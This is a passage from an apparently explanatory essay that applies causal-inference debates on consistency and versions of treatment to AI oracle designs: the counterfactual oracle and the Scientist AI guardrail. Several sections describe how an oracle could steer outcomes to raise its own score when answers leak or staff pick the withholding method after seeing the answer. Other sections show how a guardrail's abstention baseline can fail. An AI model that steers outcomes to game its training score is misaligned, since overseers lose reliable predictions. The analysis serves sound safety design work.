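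To find out which of these items matter for company 20, Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule needs a small extension. Suppose that the profit builds up evenly over a year, and that a forecast has an effect in proportion to the share of investment, over the year, that relies on it. If p is the figure that investors act on and s is that share, the profit is

6 + 0.6 · s · (p − 3).

The formula gives the original 4.2 + 0.6p when everybody relies on the figure all year (s = 1) and 6 when nobody does. Suppose also that human analysts carry on as usual and that the 6 already includes any effect they have. Each row below changes only one item of the protocol, and the oracle's answer is 6 in every row. The formula and these changes are invented for illustration.

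| Item | Protocol | Departure | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is denied the answer | Everyone | Clients who hold a quarter of the money read it | 6.45 |
| What people see instead | Nothing | Last quarter's forecast of 4 | 6.6 |
| What they know | A random draw erases some answers | Half of them think the system hides forecasts for the three weakest companies | 5.4 |
| Other forecasters | Rival oracles share the same draw | A rival oracle publishes a forecast of 6 | 7.8 |
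| How long | Until the year's accounts are final | Operators release the answer after six months | 6.9 |
| What happens afterwards | The answer stays sealed | Operators publish it, and investors mistake it for next year's forecast | 7.8 next year |

With all six items as the protocol has them, the profit is 6. Every departure changes it, but they are not equally serious. If privileged clients read the answer, or operators release it halfway through the year, the oracle's own words influence the outcome that decides its score, and the incentive to steer returns. Even an oracle that does not plan ahead would drift if operators kept training it on such episodes. Its answer a would settle where

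a = 6 + 0.6 · s · (a − 3),

which is about 6.5 with a quarter of the money and about 7.3 with half of the year. Publishing old answers causes a slower drift of the same kind, as leaving them on display did.

An old figure, a misunderstood lack of a forecast or a rival's forecast is less dangerous, because it changes the correct answer without giving the oracle a reason to steer the outcome. An operator who only wants to remove the oracle's incentive to steer can leave all three unspecified, provided that the oracle's answer does not affect them. But an operator who also wants to know what the resulting number means has to specify them.

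Some details of the intervention make no difference to company 20, because profit in the simulation depends only on the figures that investors act on. Examples are whether a machine overwrites the file or destroys the disk, and which random number generator makes the draw. These details correspond to the direction of running round the park.

Whether a detail matters can also depend on the rest of the protocol. Investors who have never heard of the oracle cannot misread its silence, so the protocol need not specify what they know about the draw. Or suppose a lender will rescue company 20 if its profit is likely to fall below 5, and raise it to 5. The rescue does not matter if the profit is 6, but it turns the 4.8 that follows a misread refusal into 5. The lender has the same role as rehydration treatment in the question about water. An operator can safely leave the lender out of a protocol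 for silent deletion, but not out of one for public refusal.

### How much precision is enough

No protocol is complete. The operators could also specify which website would have carried the forecast, at what hour, and how many investors were on holiday. If a "what if" question had no answer until every such detail was specified, no such question would have an answer, including those that drug trials settle. Hernán and Robins reply that absolute precision is neither necessary nor possible. They trace the demand for well-defined counterfactuals to a 2000 paper by Robins and Greenland, who had already conceded that all counterfactuals are somewhat vague.

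This reply ends the regress, but it also weakens the original claim. If vagueness is a matter of degree, "the profit without the forecast" is vaguer than "the effect of taking this pill" without being meaningless. We can measure the vagueness of a description by the spread of outcomes it allows. In the four versions of company 20, "not delivered" allows any profit from 4.8 to 7.8. If the operators add that investors see nothing, that no rival oracle answers, and that at most half of investors misread the silence, the profit must lie between 5.4 and 6. If investors also know and believe that a random draw erased the answer, the profit must be 6. VanderWeele expects investigators to tolerate different amounts of ambiguity in different contexts, and some other epidemiologists think that Hernán tolerates too little.

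Expert agreement is also a less reliable guide for forecasts than for surgery. Surgeons know from long experience which details of an operation affect survival. Nobody has comparable experience with an oracle's missing answers, and company 20's investors react as they do only because somebody wrote the rule. Relying on expert judgment also risks circularity, since one has to know how investors respond to a silence or a notice to decide which details the protocol can omit. Operators could partly avoid this by erasing some answers silently and others with a notice, at random, and comparing the profits, but this would test only the details that somebody has thought of.

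Operators do not control everything that reaches readers, either. Lundberg, who considers some vagueness unavoidable in social science, gives the example of a researcher who sends people a notification to see whether they will take a ten-minute walk. Some receive it on an iPhone and others on an Android phone. Similarly, an operator can delete a forecast from its own website, but an old one may stay on somebody else's.

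Gaps in a protocol have different consequences for the two AI designs. With the counterfactual oracle, operators carry out the erasure, so every erased episode has a definite outcome to score. The circumstances of those episodes settle whatever the protocol omitted, as the choice of surgeons did in the two surgical trials. Two operators could follow the same written protocol, one in a market without rivals and the other in a market where a rival always publishes 6. The first operator's oracle would learn to answer 6 and the second's 7.8. Each answer would be correct for its own market, but someone might mistakenly apply it to the other.

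Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI has no such episodes to determine which intervention is meant. People describe the situation to it in words, and it has to make some assumption about anything they leave out. The case for specifying the intervention first is therefore strongest for this system.

More precision is not always better. Hernán and Robins acknowledge that a researcher who specified when people became obese and by what procedure would be describing the effect of that procedure rather than of obesity. Similarly, the final version of the water question concerns one pump and eleven days in 1854. Its answer is clear but of little use to another city without the vaguer claim that water can carry cholera.

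Dong raises the same difficulty about race. Another philosopher, Marcellesi, imagines a society with two racial groups whose members are alike in education, work experience and every other possible cause of wages, so that only race could explain a gap in pay. Dong is willing to grant that race would be a cause there. But in real societies racial groups differ in many of these respects, which is part of what makes race so hard to define, so race as simplified in Marcellesi's example may not be what people wanted to know about.

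The protocol for company 20 has this weakness too. It describes a market in which every rival oracle stops publishing at the same moment, nobody outside sees the answer for a year, and investors understand and believe the reason. An investor who wants to know next year's profit is probably not in that market. If a rival is going to publish a forecast of 6, 7.8 is the more useful figure for that investor, although 6 comes from the tidier protocol. An operator deciding whether to publish needs to know what would happen under the alternative they would actually use. If that is a refusal notice, and investors are likely to misread it, the relevant profit is 4.8.

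Hernán and Robins describe one way to deal with this problem. In a *pragmatic* trial, the investigators may deliberately leave some parts of the treatment unspecified, so that patients receive the versions that occur in ordinary practice. Operators of an oracle could do the same by erasing answers at random and leaving rival forecasters alone. The oracle would then learn an average over whatever the rivals published during the erased episodes, and that average would change whenever the rivals did.

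## The view that the versions can be averaged

A pragmatic trial would give the oracle an average over whatever reached investors while its own answers were missing. Hernán and VanderWeele worked on a theory in which such an average is a causal quantity in its own right, even though it may look like a sign of a badly stated question to anyone who asks for a well-defined intervention, as Hernán did for the obesity studies. Investigators can often estimate the average without knowing which version anybody received.

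### Two claims inside consistency

The consistency condition in its usual form, "if A = a, then Y = Y(a)", makes two claims at once. VanderWeele separated them in a 2009 article, *Concerning the consistency assumption in causal inference*. The split is easiest to see in the notation of VanderWeele and Hernán's *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (2011), which a journal published two years later. Let Y(a, v) be the outcome a case would have if it received treatment a by means of version v. Treatment-variation irrelevance is the claim that

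Y(a, v) = Y(a, v′)

for every case and every pair of versions v and v′ of treatment a. If this holds, the version can drop out of the notation and Y(a) has a single value. The other claim is that the observed outcome is the potential outcome under whatever the case received. It can survive when irrelevance fails, in a longer form:

if A = a and V = v, then Y = Y(a, v),

where V is the version that the case actually received.

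Company 20 meets the longer condition but violates irrelevance. Let A be 1 if investors get the oracle's forecast and 0 if the operators withhold it. Then profit Y(0, v) is 6 for silent deletion, 6.6 for an old forecast left on display, 4.8 for a public refusal that investors misread, and 7.8 for a second oracle. The accounts will show the matching profit whichever version occurs, but Y(0) is undefined because profit depends on the version.

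Consistency can fail even when irrelevance holds. Irrelevance concerns only the ways somebody might impose a treatment, whereas consistency also requires that the treatment has the same result when it comes about by itself. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, a guide to causal methods, gives the example of breastfeeding. Mothers who choose to start may continue for longer than mothers assigned to start, so their babies may differ in weight at three months. Similarly, investors who ignore a forecast because they know something better differ from investors who never could read it. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because it learns only from answers that a machine has hidden.

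Medical examples usually put the versions on the treated side. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, a study of liver transplants, counts donor livers of differing quality as versions of the treatment but assumes that non-treatment does not vary, so survival without a transplant has only one version. That assumption may be good enough for a transplant list, but it is not true in general. One of VanderWeele and Hernán's untreated groups is people who exercise for less than 30 minutes a day, which could be anything from 0 to 29 minutes. With forecasts, most of the variation is on the untreated side.

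### The overall effect and the effect of one version

VanderWeele and Hernán's main example is surgery that any of three surgeons might perform. A patient who has to decide whether to have the operation, but cannot choose the surgeon, wants to know how such patients fare on average. So does a government that is comparing surgery with radiation for cancer, because the best surgeon cannot operate on everyone. Let V(a) be the version that a case would receive if it were given treatment a. The *overall effect* of treatment a compared with treatment a* is

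𝔼{Y(a, V(a))} − 𝔼{Y(a*, V(a*))}.

The overall effect is the average outcome if everyone were given treatment a, each in the version they would have received, minus the same average for a*. VanderWeele and Hernán call a treatment in a particular version a *regime*, and a treatment together with the rule that assigns its versions a *policy*. The overall effect compares two policies, and nobody has to know the rules that assign the versions.

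To estimate it from ordinary records, an analyst has to adjust for two sets of characteristics. The first, C, contains the usual confounders, which influence the outcome directly. The second, W, contains characteristics that influence both who gets treated and which version they get, but have no other influence on the outcome. If treated and untreated people with the same C and W would have had the same average outcomes under each policy, then

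𝔼{Y(a, V(a))} = Σ 𝔼(Y | A = a, C = c, W = w) · P(c, w),

where the sum runs over all values of c and w. Apart from W, this is the formula analysts would have used if there had been only one version, and no record of versions appears in it.

It is easy to forget to adjust for W, and VanderWeele and Hernán give a numerical example of the resulting error. In their example, W is the health plan. Half of a population belongs to each of two plans, and two surgeons operate. The chance of recovery is 50 per cent without surgery, 70 per cent with surgeon 1 and 90 per cent with surgeon 2. The first plan sends 20 per cent of its members to surgery, and surgeon 1 operates on 42 per cent of those patients. The second plan sends 60 per cent of its members to surgery, and surgeon 1 operates on 72 per cent of those patients. If everyone had surgery, surgeon 1 would operate on 57 per cent of the population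 and 78.6 per cent would recover, so the overall effect of surgery is 28.6 percentage points. But three quarters of the people who actually had surgery belong to the second plan, so surgeon 1 operated on 64.5 per cent of them and only 77.1 per cent recovered. Comparing them with the people who did not have surgery therefore gives an effect of 27.1 points. An analyst who looked only for direct causes of recovery would not have adjusted for the health plan.

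If a random draw decides who receives the treatment, W is empty, because nothing can influence both the draw and the choice of version. This is true of the counterfactual oracle, so its operators can estimate the overall effect of withholding answers without logging how they withheld each one.

The effect of a single version requires more. Its formula is

𝔼{Y(a, v)} = Σ 𝔼(Y | A = a, V = v, C = c) · P(c),

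summed over c. The analyst now needs to know which version each case received, and C has to include everything that influences both the version and the outcome, so that among people with the same C the version is as good as random. Randomising the treatment does not secure this, as the trial that sent its high-risk patients to experienced surgeons illustrates.

An analyst who can meet these stronger conditions can also predict the result of a mix of versions that nobody has tried. Let g(v | c) be the share of each version that a planner wants to assign to people with characteristics c. The average outcome is then

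Σ 𝔼(Y | A = a, V = v, C = c) · g(v | c) · P(c),

summed over v and c. VanderWeele and Hernán apply this idea to a study by Taubman and colleagues of heart disease if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. One intervention brings people who exercise less up to exactly 30 minutes. Another gives each of them a duration drawn at random from similar people who already exercise for 30 minutes or more. Both interventions satisfy the slogan "at least 30 minutes", but people exercise for longer under the second. The formula could also estimate how black patients on a ventilator would fare if they received the same quality of monitoring as white patients.

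Sometimes the version comes before the treatment, as with loneliness, which many different events can cause. VanderWeele and Hernán use data on 229 older adults in Chicago, whom they divide at a loneliness score of 35 on a scale from 20 to 80. The lonelier group later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). If they measured every confounder, 2.44 estimates the difference between the arms of an imaginary trial that gives people in one arm a loneliness score drawn from those above 35, and people in the other a score drawn from the rest. VanderWeele and Hernán doubt that they did, and add that nobody could run the trial.

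Historical data on missing forecasts would have the same structure. An analyst might compare days when a bank published no forecast with days when it did, but investors would have had no forecast because of a holiday, a lawsuit or a computer failure. The estimate would average over those reasons. The analyst would have to adjust for whatever causes both the reason and the profit, which is hard without knowing the reasons. VanderWeele makes the same point about ill-defined exposures generally in his 2018 appendix. Investigators can read such an estimate as a weighted average over more precise versions, but that reading is harder to defend when they do not know the weights.

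### The average that the counterfactual oracle learns

Armstrong and O'Rourke's random draw settles whether the operators withhold an answer. It does not settle how, so an oracle that trains on a mixture of methods learns the average outcome under that mixture. Suppose operators withhold company 20's forecast by silent deletion 70 per cent of the time and by each of the other three methods 10 per cent of the time. The average profit is

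0.7 × 6 + 0.1 × 6.6 + 0.1 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 7.8 = 6.12.

If they refuse publicly 70 per cent of the time and use each of the other versions 10 per cent of the time, it is 5.40. Publishing a forecast of 6 gives a profit of 7.8 in either case.

| Silent deletion / old forecast / refusal / second oracle | Average profit when withheld | Effect of publishing 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 per cent | 6.12 | 1.68 |
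| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 per cent | 6.30 | 1.50 |
| 10 / 10 / 70 / 10 per cent | 5.40 | 2.40 |
| 50 / 0 / 50 / 0 per cent | 5.40 | 2.40 |

The effect of publishing rises from 1.68 to 2.40 although nothing about the company, its investors or the forecast has changed. Every figure in the table is correct for its own policy. The last two rows have the same average, so a reader who knows only that the oracle answered 5.40 cannot tell which policy produced that answer.

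A mixture also leaves errors that training cannot remove. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, the squared error on erased episodes fell to zero. Under the first mixture, the best possible answer, 6.12, still has a mean squared error of about 0.49, and under the third, the best answer, 5.40, has a mean squared error of about 1.01, because no single answer can match four different profits. In a simulation without noise, the programmers would see from the remaining error that their erasures were not all alike. Real profits vary for many other reasons, so the programmers would probably not notice it.

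VanderWeele and Hernán warn that "treatment is on average better than control" is ambiguous for the same reason. Even if it is true under current policies, some rarely used version of the control could be better than the treatment. Suppose last quarter's forecast for company 20 had been 8 instead of 4. Leaving it on display would produce a profit of 4.2 + 4.8 = 9, more than publishing the new forecast of 6 would. But with the first mixture, the average profit when forecasts are withheld would be only 6.36, so publishing would still look better.

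If staff see an erased answer before they decide how to withhold it, the oracle can influence the weights. Suppose they refuse publicly if the answer is below 5 and delete it silently otherwise. An answer of 6 leads to silent deletion and a profit of 6, while an answer of 4.8 leads to a refusal and a profit of 4.8. Both answers are fixed points and get a perfect score, although no investor reads either one. If profits were slightly easier to predict after a refusal, an oracle that maximised its score would answer 4.8. Staff should therefore choose the method before the oracle answers, or without seeing its answer.

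Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI has no erased episodes from which to get the weights, so it would base them on its beliefs about how forecasts usually go missing. It may report 5.40 because it thinks deletion and refusal are equally likely, while the people who asked meant only deletion. The answer would be a proper average, but its weights would not match any policy that anybody has adopted.

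### Another market, another mix

Hernán and VanderWeele discuss such averages in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011). A *compound treatment* is one that people can implement in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity". They describe difficulties in using its estimated effect to inform decisions. The table shows this difficulty for company 20. An operator who mostly deletes answers silently finds that publishing 6 adds 1.68 to the profit. A second operator, who normally refuses in public, reads this result and expects the same gain, but would gain 2.40.

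Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, draw a harsher conclusion from a similar example. A trial assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week, but unknown to the researchers, some rides are flat and others hilly. Some people lose weight only on flat rides, where they go faster, some only on hilly rides, and some on either. Schwartz and colleagues say the effect of cycling is not precisely definable here, because it depends on the share of hilly rides in that particular study and on the share of people who respond differently to the two kinds of ride. VanderWeele and Hernán would accept both dependencies and still call the result an effect of the policy that sent some people to the hills. The dispute is partly about words, since neither side would apply the result to people who ride only on flat ground.

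Schwartz and colleagues also write that the more sophisticated methods for multiple versions need data that represent the versions. That is true for estimating the effect of one version or of a new mix, but not for the overall effect. An operator therefore needs a log of versions to apply a result elsewhere. If the first operator has recorded that the profits were 6, 6.6, 4.8 and 7.8 under the four methods, and the choice of method was unrelated to the company's prospects, the second can apply different weights and get 5.40. Without a log, an operator who knows only that at least 70 per cent of the erasures were silent deletions, and that every method leads to a profit between 4.8 and 7.8, can still place the average between 5.64 and 6.54.

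Reweighting assumes that each method has the same result however often people use it, but the result of a refusal may depend on how common refusals are. If an operator refuses most of the time, for strong and weak companies alike, investors have reason to stop taking a refusal as bad news. Suppose only half of the investors still misread refusals once they are familiar. The profit after a refusal is then 5.4, and the average under the third mixture is 5.82 instead of the 5.40 predicted from the log.

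This is a case of *interference*, in which treating some cases affects the outcomes of others. The statistician Donald Rubin's *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA, is that there is no interference and there are no relevant versions of the treatment. The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman has argued that valid causal inference mostly does not need SUTVA. According to *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), a blog post about her conference talk, she holds that researchers can now model such spillovers without much difficulty. The post endorses her view but describes separating out spillovers as an ill-posed inverse problem, meaning that the data alone do not determine the answer and researchers need reasonable prior assumptions to solve it. An oracle's operators have little experience on which to base those assumptions.

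### When staff choose the version because trouble is coming

Staff who are free to choose a method will sometimes base the choice on facts about the company. They might delete a routine forecast and say nothing, but put out a public notice when they hear that a factory is about to close, because they expect questions. A random draw still decides which answers the operators withhold, so the average over all erased episodes remains a valid estimate of the outcome under the staff's policy. Comparing the methods with each other is not valid, because the companies' circumstances influenced which method the staff used.

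An invented case gives an idea of the size of the error. Company 20 has trouble in one episode out of five, which lowers its undisturbed profit from 6 to 4. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule, a refusal that investors take as a forecast of 1 leads to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 = 4.8 in normal episodes and 0.7 × 4 + 0.6 = 3.4 in troubled ones. Staff always refuse when they see trouble and otherwise always delete the answer silently. In their records, profit averages 6 after deletions and 3.4 after refusals, so refusing appears to lower profit by 2.6. But average profit would have been 5.6 if staff had deleted every answer silently and 4.52 if they had refused every time, so refusing actually lowers it by 1.08.

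An oracle with no information about the trouble would learn to answer 5.48, the average under the staff's policy. One that could see the trouble coming would answer 6 in normal times and 3.4 in troubled ones. The closure will cost the company 2, but investors who read a published answer of 3.4 might well think it will cost 2.6. The extra 0.6 is the damage a notice would do, and nobody has issued one this time because the operators published the forecast instead.

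Recording the trouble would not be enough to separate the two. The formula for a single version compares refusals with deletions among episodes that are alike in C, but no troubled episode here has a silent deletion, so positivity fails. Operators could solve the problem by randomizing the method as well as the treatment, which would satisfy VanderWeele and Hernán's stronger condition. Staff would then sometimes have to stay silent when they had good reason to put out a notice, and they might refuse to do so for a bank close to failure.

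### Bounds for versions that nobody recorded

Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, propose a method for studies in which relevant versions of the treatment may exist but the data do not identify them. In their introductory example, which uses made-up figures, golfers on a short hole who take a putter for their second shot finish in two strokes or fewer far more often than those who take an iron. Skill and luck both make a golfer more likely to reach the green, and a ball near the hole leads both to the use of a putter and to a good score. They treat the position of the ball as a version of the treatment. The ball's position has the same role as the trouble that prompts staff to refuse.

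They give each person chances instead of fixed outcomes. Let r(x) be a person's chance of the outcome if somebody sets the treatment to x, and n(x) the chance when treatment x comes about in the ordinary way. Consistency now means that n(x) = r(x) for everyone. Researchers want the average of r(1) − r(0), which Knaeble and colleagues call τ, but data bear more directly on the average of n(1) − n(0), which they call ψ. The gap between the two is a single number,

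K = average of [n(1) − r(1)] − [n(0) − r(0)],

so that τ = ψ − K. If other methods place ψ between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, then τ lies between L − K and U − K. Nothing in the data determines K. The researchers have to argue for a value from what they know of the subject.

In an American survey of 6,605 people, about 34 per cent of marijuana users had also used hard drugs, against 3 per cent of others. Knaeble and colleagues first allow for background differences between people, using studies of identical twins to limit how much of drug use these could explain. This puts ψ between 0.15 and 0.52. They then judge that K could plausibly be 0.15 or more, since users may differ in unrecorded ways such as drinking. A value that high brings the lower limit for τ down to zero. They conclude that chance events after conception cause some hard drug use, but that marijuana use may not be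 one of those events. The analysis is useful because it states how large the hidden bias would have to be for the data to be consistent with marijuana having no effect.

Randomisation removes the uncertainty about ψ but leaves K. Of the 43,448 people in the Covid-19 vaccine trial that Knaeble and colleagues discuss, 162 fell ill in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. K was probably close to zero, because nobody knew who had received what. If participants had known, those on placebo might have washed their hands more and those with the vaccine less, and the trial would have measured vaccination together with awareness of it. Knaeble and colleagues cite results from an open-label phase, in which the vaccine's benefit was no longer apparent, as consistent with this. The support is weak, because the article they cite followed participants in a trial of another vaccine, although they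 describe it as a phase of the same trial, and because a later phase can differ in more than what people know.

The two pairs of conditions concern different quantities, so their claim that randomisation is not enough does not contradict VanderWeele and Hernán, for whom it is. A lottery is enough to estimate the effect of vaccination as the trial delivered it, including any effect of people knowing they were vaccinated, but not the effect of the vaccine alone. Similarly, an oracle's operator can choose to estimate the effect of withholding as the staff practise it or the effect of silent deletion, which leaves investors unaware that anything is missing.

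The method needs an outcome that either happens or does not, so take the event that company 20's profit exceeds 5. It is certain if the operators publish a forecast of 6 or withhold it by any method except a misread refusal. Suppose they refuse in one erased episode out of ten but keep no log. They would see withholding lower the chance of the event by 0.1. Silent deletion has no effect, so the correct K is −0.1. An operator who was sure that refusals made up no more than a tenth of the erasures would place both K and the effect of silent deletion between −0.1 and 0, a range that includes the right value for each. If staff had refused seven times out of ten, the observed drop would be 0.7, and the same operator would place the effect of silent deletion between −0.7 and −0.6, which excludes the true value of zero.

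Treating outcomes as chances also changes what counts as a well-defined intervention. VanderWeele's definition allows an intervention to have a single probability distribution of outcomes instead of a single value. If staff choose their method by habit, with probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, then "the operators withhold the forecast" gives company 20 one definite distribution of profits and is unambiguous by that standard. Spiegelman made the related point in a talk that real-world outcomes are stochastic. But the distribution is definite only because it includes the staff's habits. An investor can treat those habits as chance, like the weather, but the operator deciding whether to publish can change them.

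## The view that the causal model defines the counterfactual

Averaging treats "the operators withhold the forecast" as a mixture of several actions. Judea Pearl instead holds that the effect of a variable X on an outcome Y depends on the equations that connect them, not on how anyone changes X. On this view, company 20 has one profit without the forecast, and the spread from 4.8 to 7.8 comes from the side effects of the ways people might withhold it.

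### Consistency as a theorem

VanderWeele, Cole and Frangakis had concluded that consistency is an assumption and that it excludes side effects of a treatment on the outcome. Pearl replied in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* (2010) that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no amendment, even where different versions of a treatment have side effects.

In a causal model, Y(x) is the value that Y takes under do(X = x). Suppose the model's own equations already give X = x in some case. Replacing the equation for X with X = x then leaves the value of X unchanged, so every other equation receives the same inputs as before and Y keeps its value. Therefore if X = x, then Y = Y(x). Philosophers who analyse counterfactuals through possible worlds reach the same result. For them, "had X been x" concerns the closest world to ours in which X is x, and if X already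 is x, that world is ours.

If consistency cannot fail, the dispute over obesity must have another source, and in a 2018 paper Pearl traces it to a confusion between the "if" clause of a counterfactual and the means of making it true. In "had this person's body mass index been 25", the clause describes a state of the body, and a diet is only a means of reaching it. As Pearl reads it, Donald Rubin's notation always puts a treatment where the state should go, so Rubin had to assume that the treatment has no side effects. Pearl instead treats side effects as an estimation problem, which researchers must allow for when they use data from real diets. In a 2015 blog post with the same title, he compared Hernán and Taubman's argument to saying that because telescopes are imperfect, stars do not move.

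The expression do(obesity = x) refers to the smallest hypothetical change that would set obesity to x and leave everything else intact, above all the bodily processes that respond to obesity. Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" raising the fat content of a certain muscle by 1 per cent, without touching diet or exercise, and watching what the body does. No human experimenter could do this, but he sees no reason why that should make the result vague. Anyone who wants the effect of changing obesity by some means a can write doₐ(X = x), a different operator that gives a different answer.

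Pearl also points to tyre pressure. Nobody can change it without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of air, yet we still discuss its effect on how bumpy a ride is. Epidemiologists who insist on well-defined interventions could accept this example, because they object only when it matters how the cause was changed, and the ride is presumably about the same whether somebody pumped in more air or the sun warmed the tyre. Pearl's other example, blood pressure, is harder for them to answer. He argues that if an effect is ill-defined whenever the outcome depends on how somebody changed the cause, then blood pressure has no well-defined effect on any organ, and it is hard to see why doctors measure it.

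### The use of an effect that nobody can produce

In a comment under the 2015 post, Pearl imagined two results from a study of obesity. In one, each extra unit of obesity shortens life by 20 years, apart from any side effects, so the search for a weight-loss drug is well worth the money. In the other, a unit costs a tenth of a year, and even a perfect drug would gain a patient about a month. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gave the reasoning a formula. Let I be something people can do, such as starting a diet, and suppose that it affects Y only by changing X. Then

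𝔼(Y | do(I)) = Σ P(x | do(I)) · 𝔼(Y | do(x)),

where the sum runs over the values of X. If 𝔼(Y | do(x)) is the same for every x, no diet that works through X can make any difference to Y. If a diet has a larger effect than the formula allows, the excess must be a side effect.

This fits company 20 well. Let X be the figure that investors act on, which can be "none". Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule gives a profit of 6 for "none" and 4.2 + 0.6x for a figure x. A public refusal, an old forecast left on display and a rival's forecast are then three ways of changing X, and the resulting profits are points on one curve. An operator who has never issued a refusal could work out its effect in advance. If a notice has a 50% chance of leading investors to infer a forecast of 1 and otherwise leaves them with no figure, the expected profit is 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.4. For this calculation, the operator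 needs a survey of what investors infer from notices, but no record of profits after refusals.

Pearl makes the same point about machine learning. A system that tries actions and observes rewards learns about the actions it tried, and needs a causal model to go further. A counterfactual oracle trained only on silent deletions is in this position, because its answer of 6 alone does not indicate the profit after a refusal.

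The calculation assumes that a notice affects profit only through the figure investors act on. If the notice also triggers a halt in trading, the formula gives the wrong answer. Pearl accepts that claims about variables nobody can set need indirect tests. In one of his models, investigators randomise something they can control and compare its measured effect with the effect the model implies from observational records. A mismatch refutes the model. An operator could run a similar check by randomising the method of withholding and asking investors which figure they relied on. If profits differed by method among investors who relied on the same figure, profit would depend on more than the figure.

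### Abstention as a value of a variable

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI uses Pearl's operator directly. In their 2026 paper, they distinguish Q(y | x), the probability that the trained system assigns to y given x, from Q̃(y | x), the prediction that people or a surrounding program release. The released prediction is a variable in the causal model, so do(Q̃(y | x) = q) sets it to the number q, and the system must be able to forecast what follows. Setting it may change the system's beliefs about the future but not about the past. The variable can also take the value *noprediction*, meaning that the system releases no number for that question.

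Bengio and colleagues use the missing answer to measure how much harm releasing an answer would add. The counterfactual oracle instead uses erasures to remove an incentive to steer. The Scientist AI does not need them for that purpose, because the consequences of releasing its answers must never serve as a reward in training.

Their measure uses log-odds. For a probability p,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

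so adding 0.3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.35. Let H be a harmful event that the designers have specified, and c the context in which the question arrives. A component called the *guardrail* calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = noprediction)),

and withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold α. The rule for releasing answers to all other questions stays the same in both terms. So the baseline for a single answer is a world in which the system abstains on that question and behaves as usual on the rest.

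A second baseline applies to the whole system. Let γ be the complete policy of answering and withholding that the guardrail produces, and P the ideal probabilities that training aims at. The total added risk is

a = logit P(H | do(Q̃ = γ)) − logit P(H | do(Q̃ ≡ noprediction)),

where the last term describes a system that abstains on every question. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if a exceeds a limit that people have set in advance. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, so the guarantee depends on what the world would be like if the system never answered anything.

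The two baselines can give different results. If ten releases each add 0.2 to the log-odds and the additions sum, each release passes a threshold of 0.3, but together they raise a risk of 2 per cent to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable releases could combine in this way, and leave it to whoever builds a concrete system to show that the total stays within the limit.

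Rewording a question causes a subtler problem. Suppose users can ask the same thing in two ways, and the probability of harm is 3 per cent if the system answers either version and 2 per cent if it answers neither. If the system's rule is to answer the second version, withholding the first achieves nothing, so Δ is zero and the guardrail releases both. If the rule is to withhold the second version, releasing the first adds about 0.42 to the log-odds, and at a threshold of 0.3 the guardrail withholds both. Both policies are self-consistent. Only a comparison with never answering shows that the first is riskier, which is a good reason to have the second baseline.

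### A threshold that gives opposite decisions

Bengio and colleagues note that their framework assumes withholding is the conservative option, with inaction as the default when the system abstains. They write that the right threshold needs a separate analysis when abstention carries its own risks.

The caveat can change whether the guardrail releases an answer. Suppose depositors ask whether a certain bank will fail this month, and H is a run on the bank. Suppose also that a run has a probability of 3 per cent if the system releases its answer, 2 per cent if somebody silently withholds it, and 4 per cent if the system publicly refuses to answer, because some depositors take the refusal as bad news. The log-odds are about −3.48 for release, −3.89 for silence and −3.18 for refusal, so releasing the answer raises the log-odds of a run by about 0.42 compared with silence and lowers them by about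 0.30 compared with refusal. With a threshold of 0.3, the guardrail withholds the answer if *noprediction* means silence and releases it if *noprediction* means refusal.

The outcome also depends on what the operator then does:

| Abstention that the guardrail assumes | Abstention that the operator practises | Guardrail's decision | Probability of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Silence | Withhold | 2 per cent |
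| Silence | Public refusal | Withhold | 4 per cent |
| Public refusal | Public refusal | Release | 3 per cent |
| Public refusal | Silence | Release | 3 per cent |

The second row is the worst case. The guardrail withholds an answer to prevent a run, but the notice shown in its place makes a run more likely than the answer would have. The operator would not notice this from the calculation, because 2 per cent looks like a conservative baseline. To discover that the caveat applies, someone has to estimate the risk after a public refusal, which requires a model that distinguishes refusal from silence.

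If the system does not know which of the two its operator practises, it would average over both. If it assigns them equal probability, its estimate of harm after abstention is 3 per cent, the same as after release, and it releases the answer. With a threshold of 0.3, it would withhold the answer only if it were about 88 per cent sure of silence. A Bayesian system should treat uncertainty about a fact this way, but the operator knows this fact and could state it in the context c.

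### Which variable stands for delivery

Pearl's definition gives one answer for each model and variable, but it does not determine which variable to put in the model. The consistency theorem holds for whatever X the modeller chooses. If X leaves out something that affects the outcome, the modeller has to include it through other equations or background facts.

Pearl partly concedes this for obesity. He agrees that body mass index is only a coarse proxy and that researchers should ideally describe obesity by a list of many factors. In the 2015 post he assumes that they can reach some consensus on the list, but much of the disagreement is about that list. A poor choice leads to the problem Dong found with total cholesterol. do(X = x) may be as definite as Pearl says if researchers choose the right list. A model that uses body mass index alone still gives a single number, but that number depends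 on which mixture of bodies the modeller has in mind.

For company 20, a modeller has at least three candidates:

| Variable | Its value when the forecast is withheld | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether investors can read the oracle's answer | No | 6, 6.6, 4.8 or 7.8, depending on the model's other equations |
| What appears on the oracle's page | Blank, an old figure or a notice | 6, 6.6 or 4.8, or 7.8 if a rival publishes 6 and the page is blank |
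| The figure investors act on | None | 6 |

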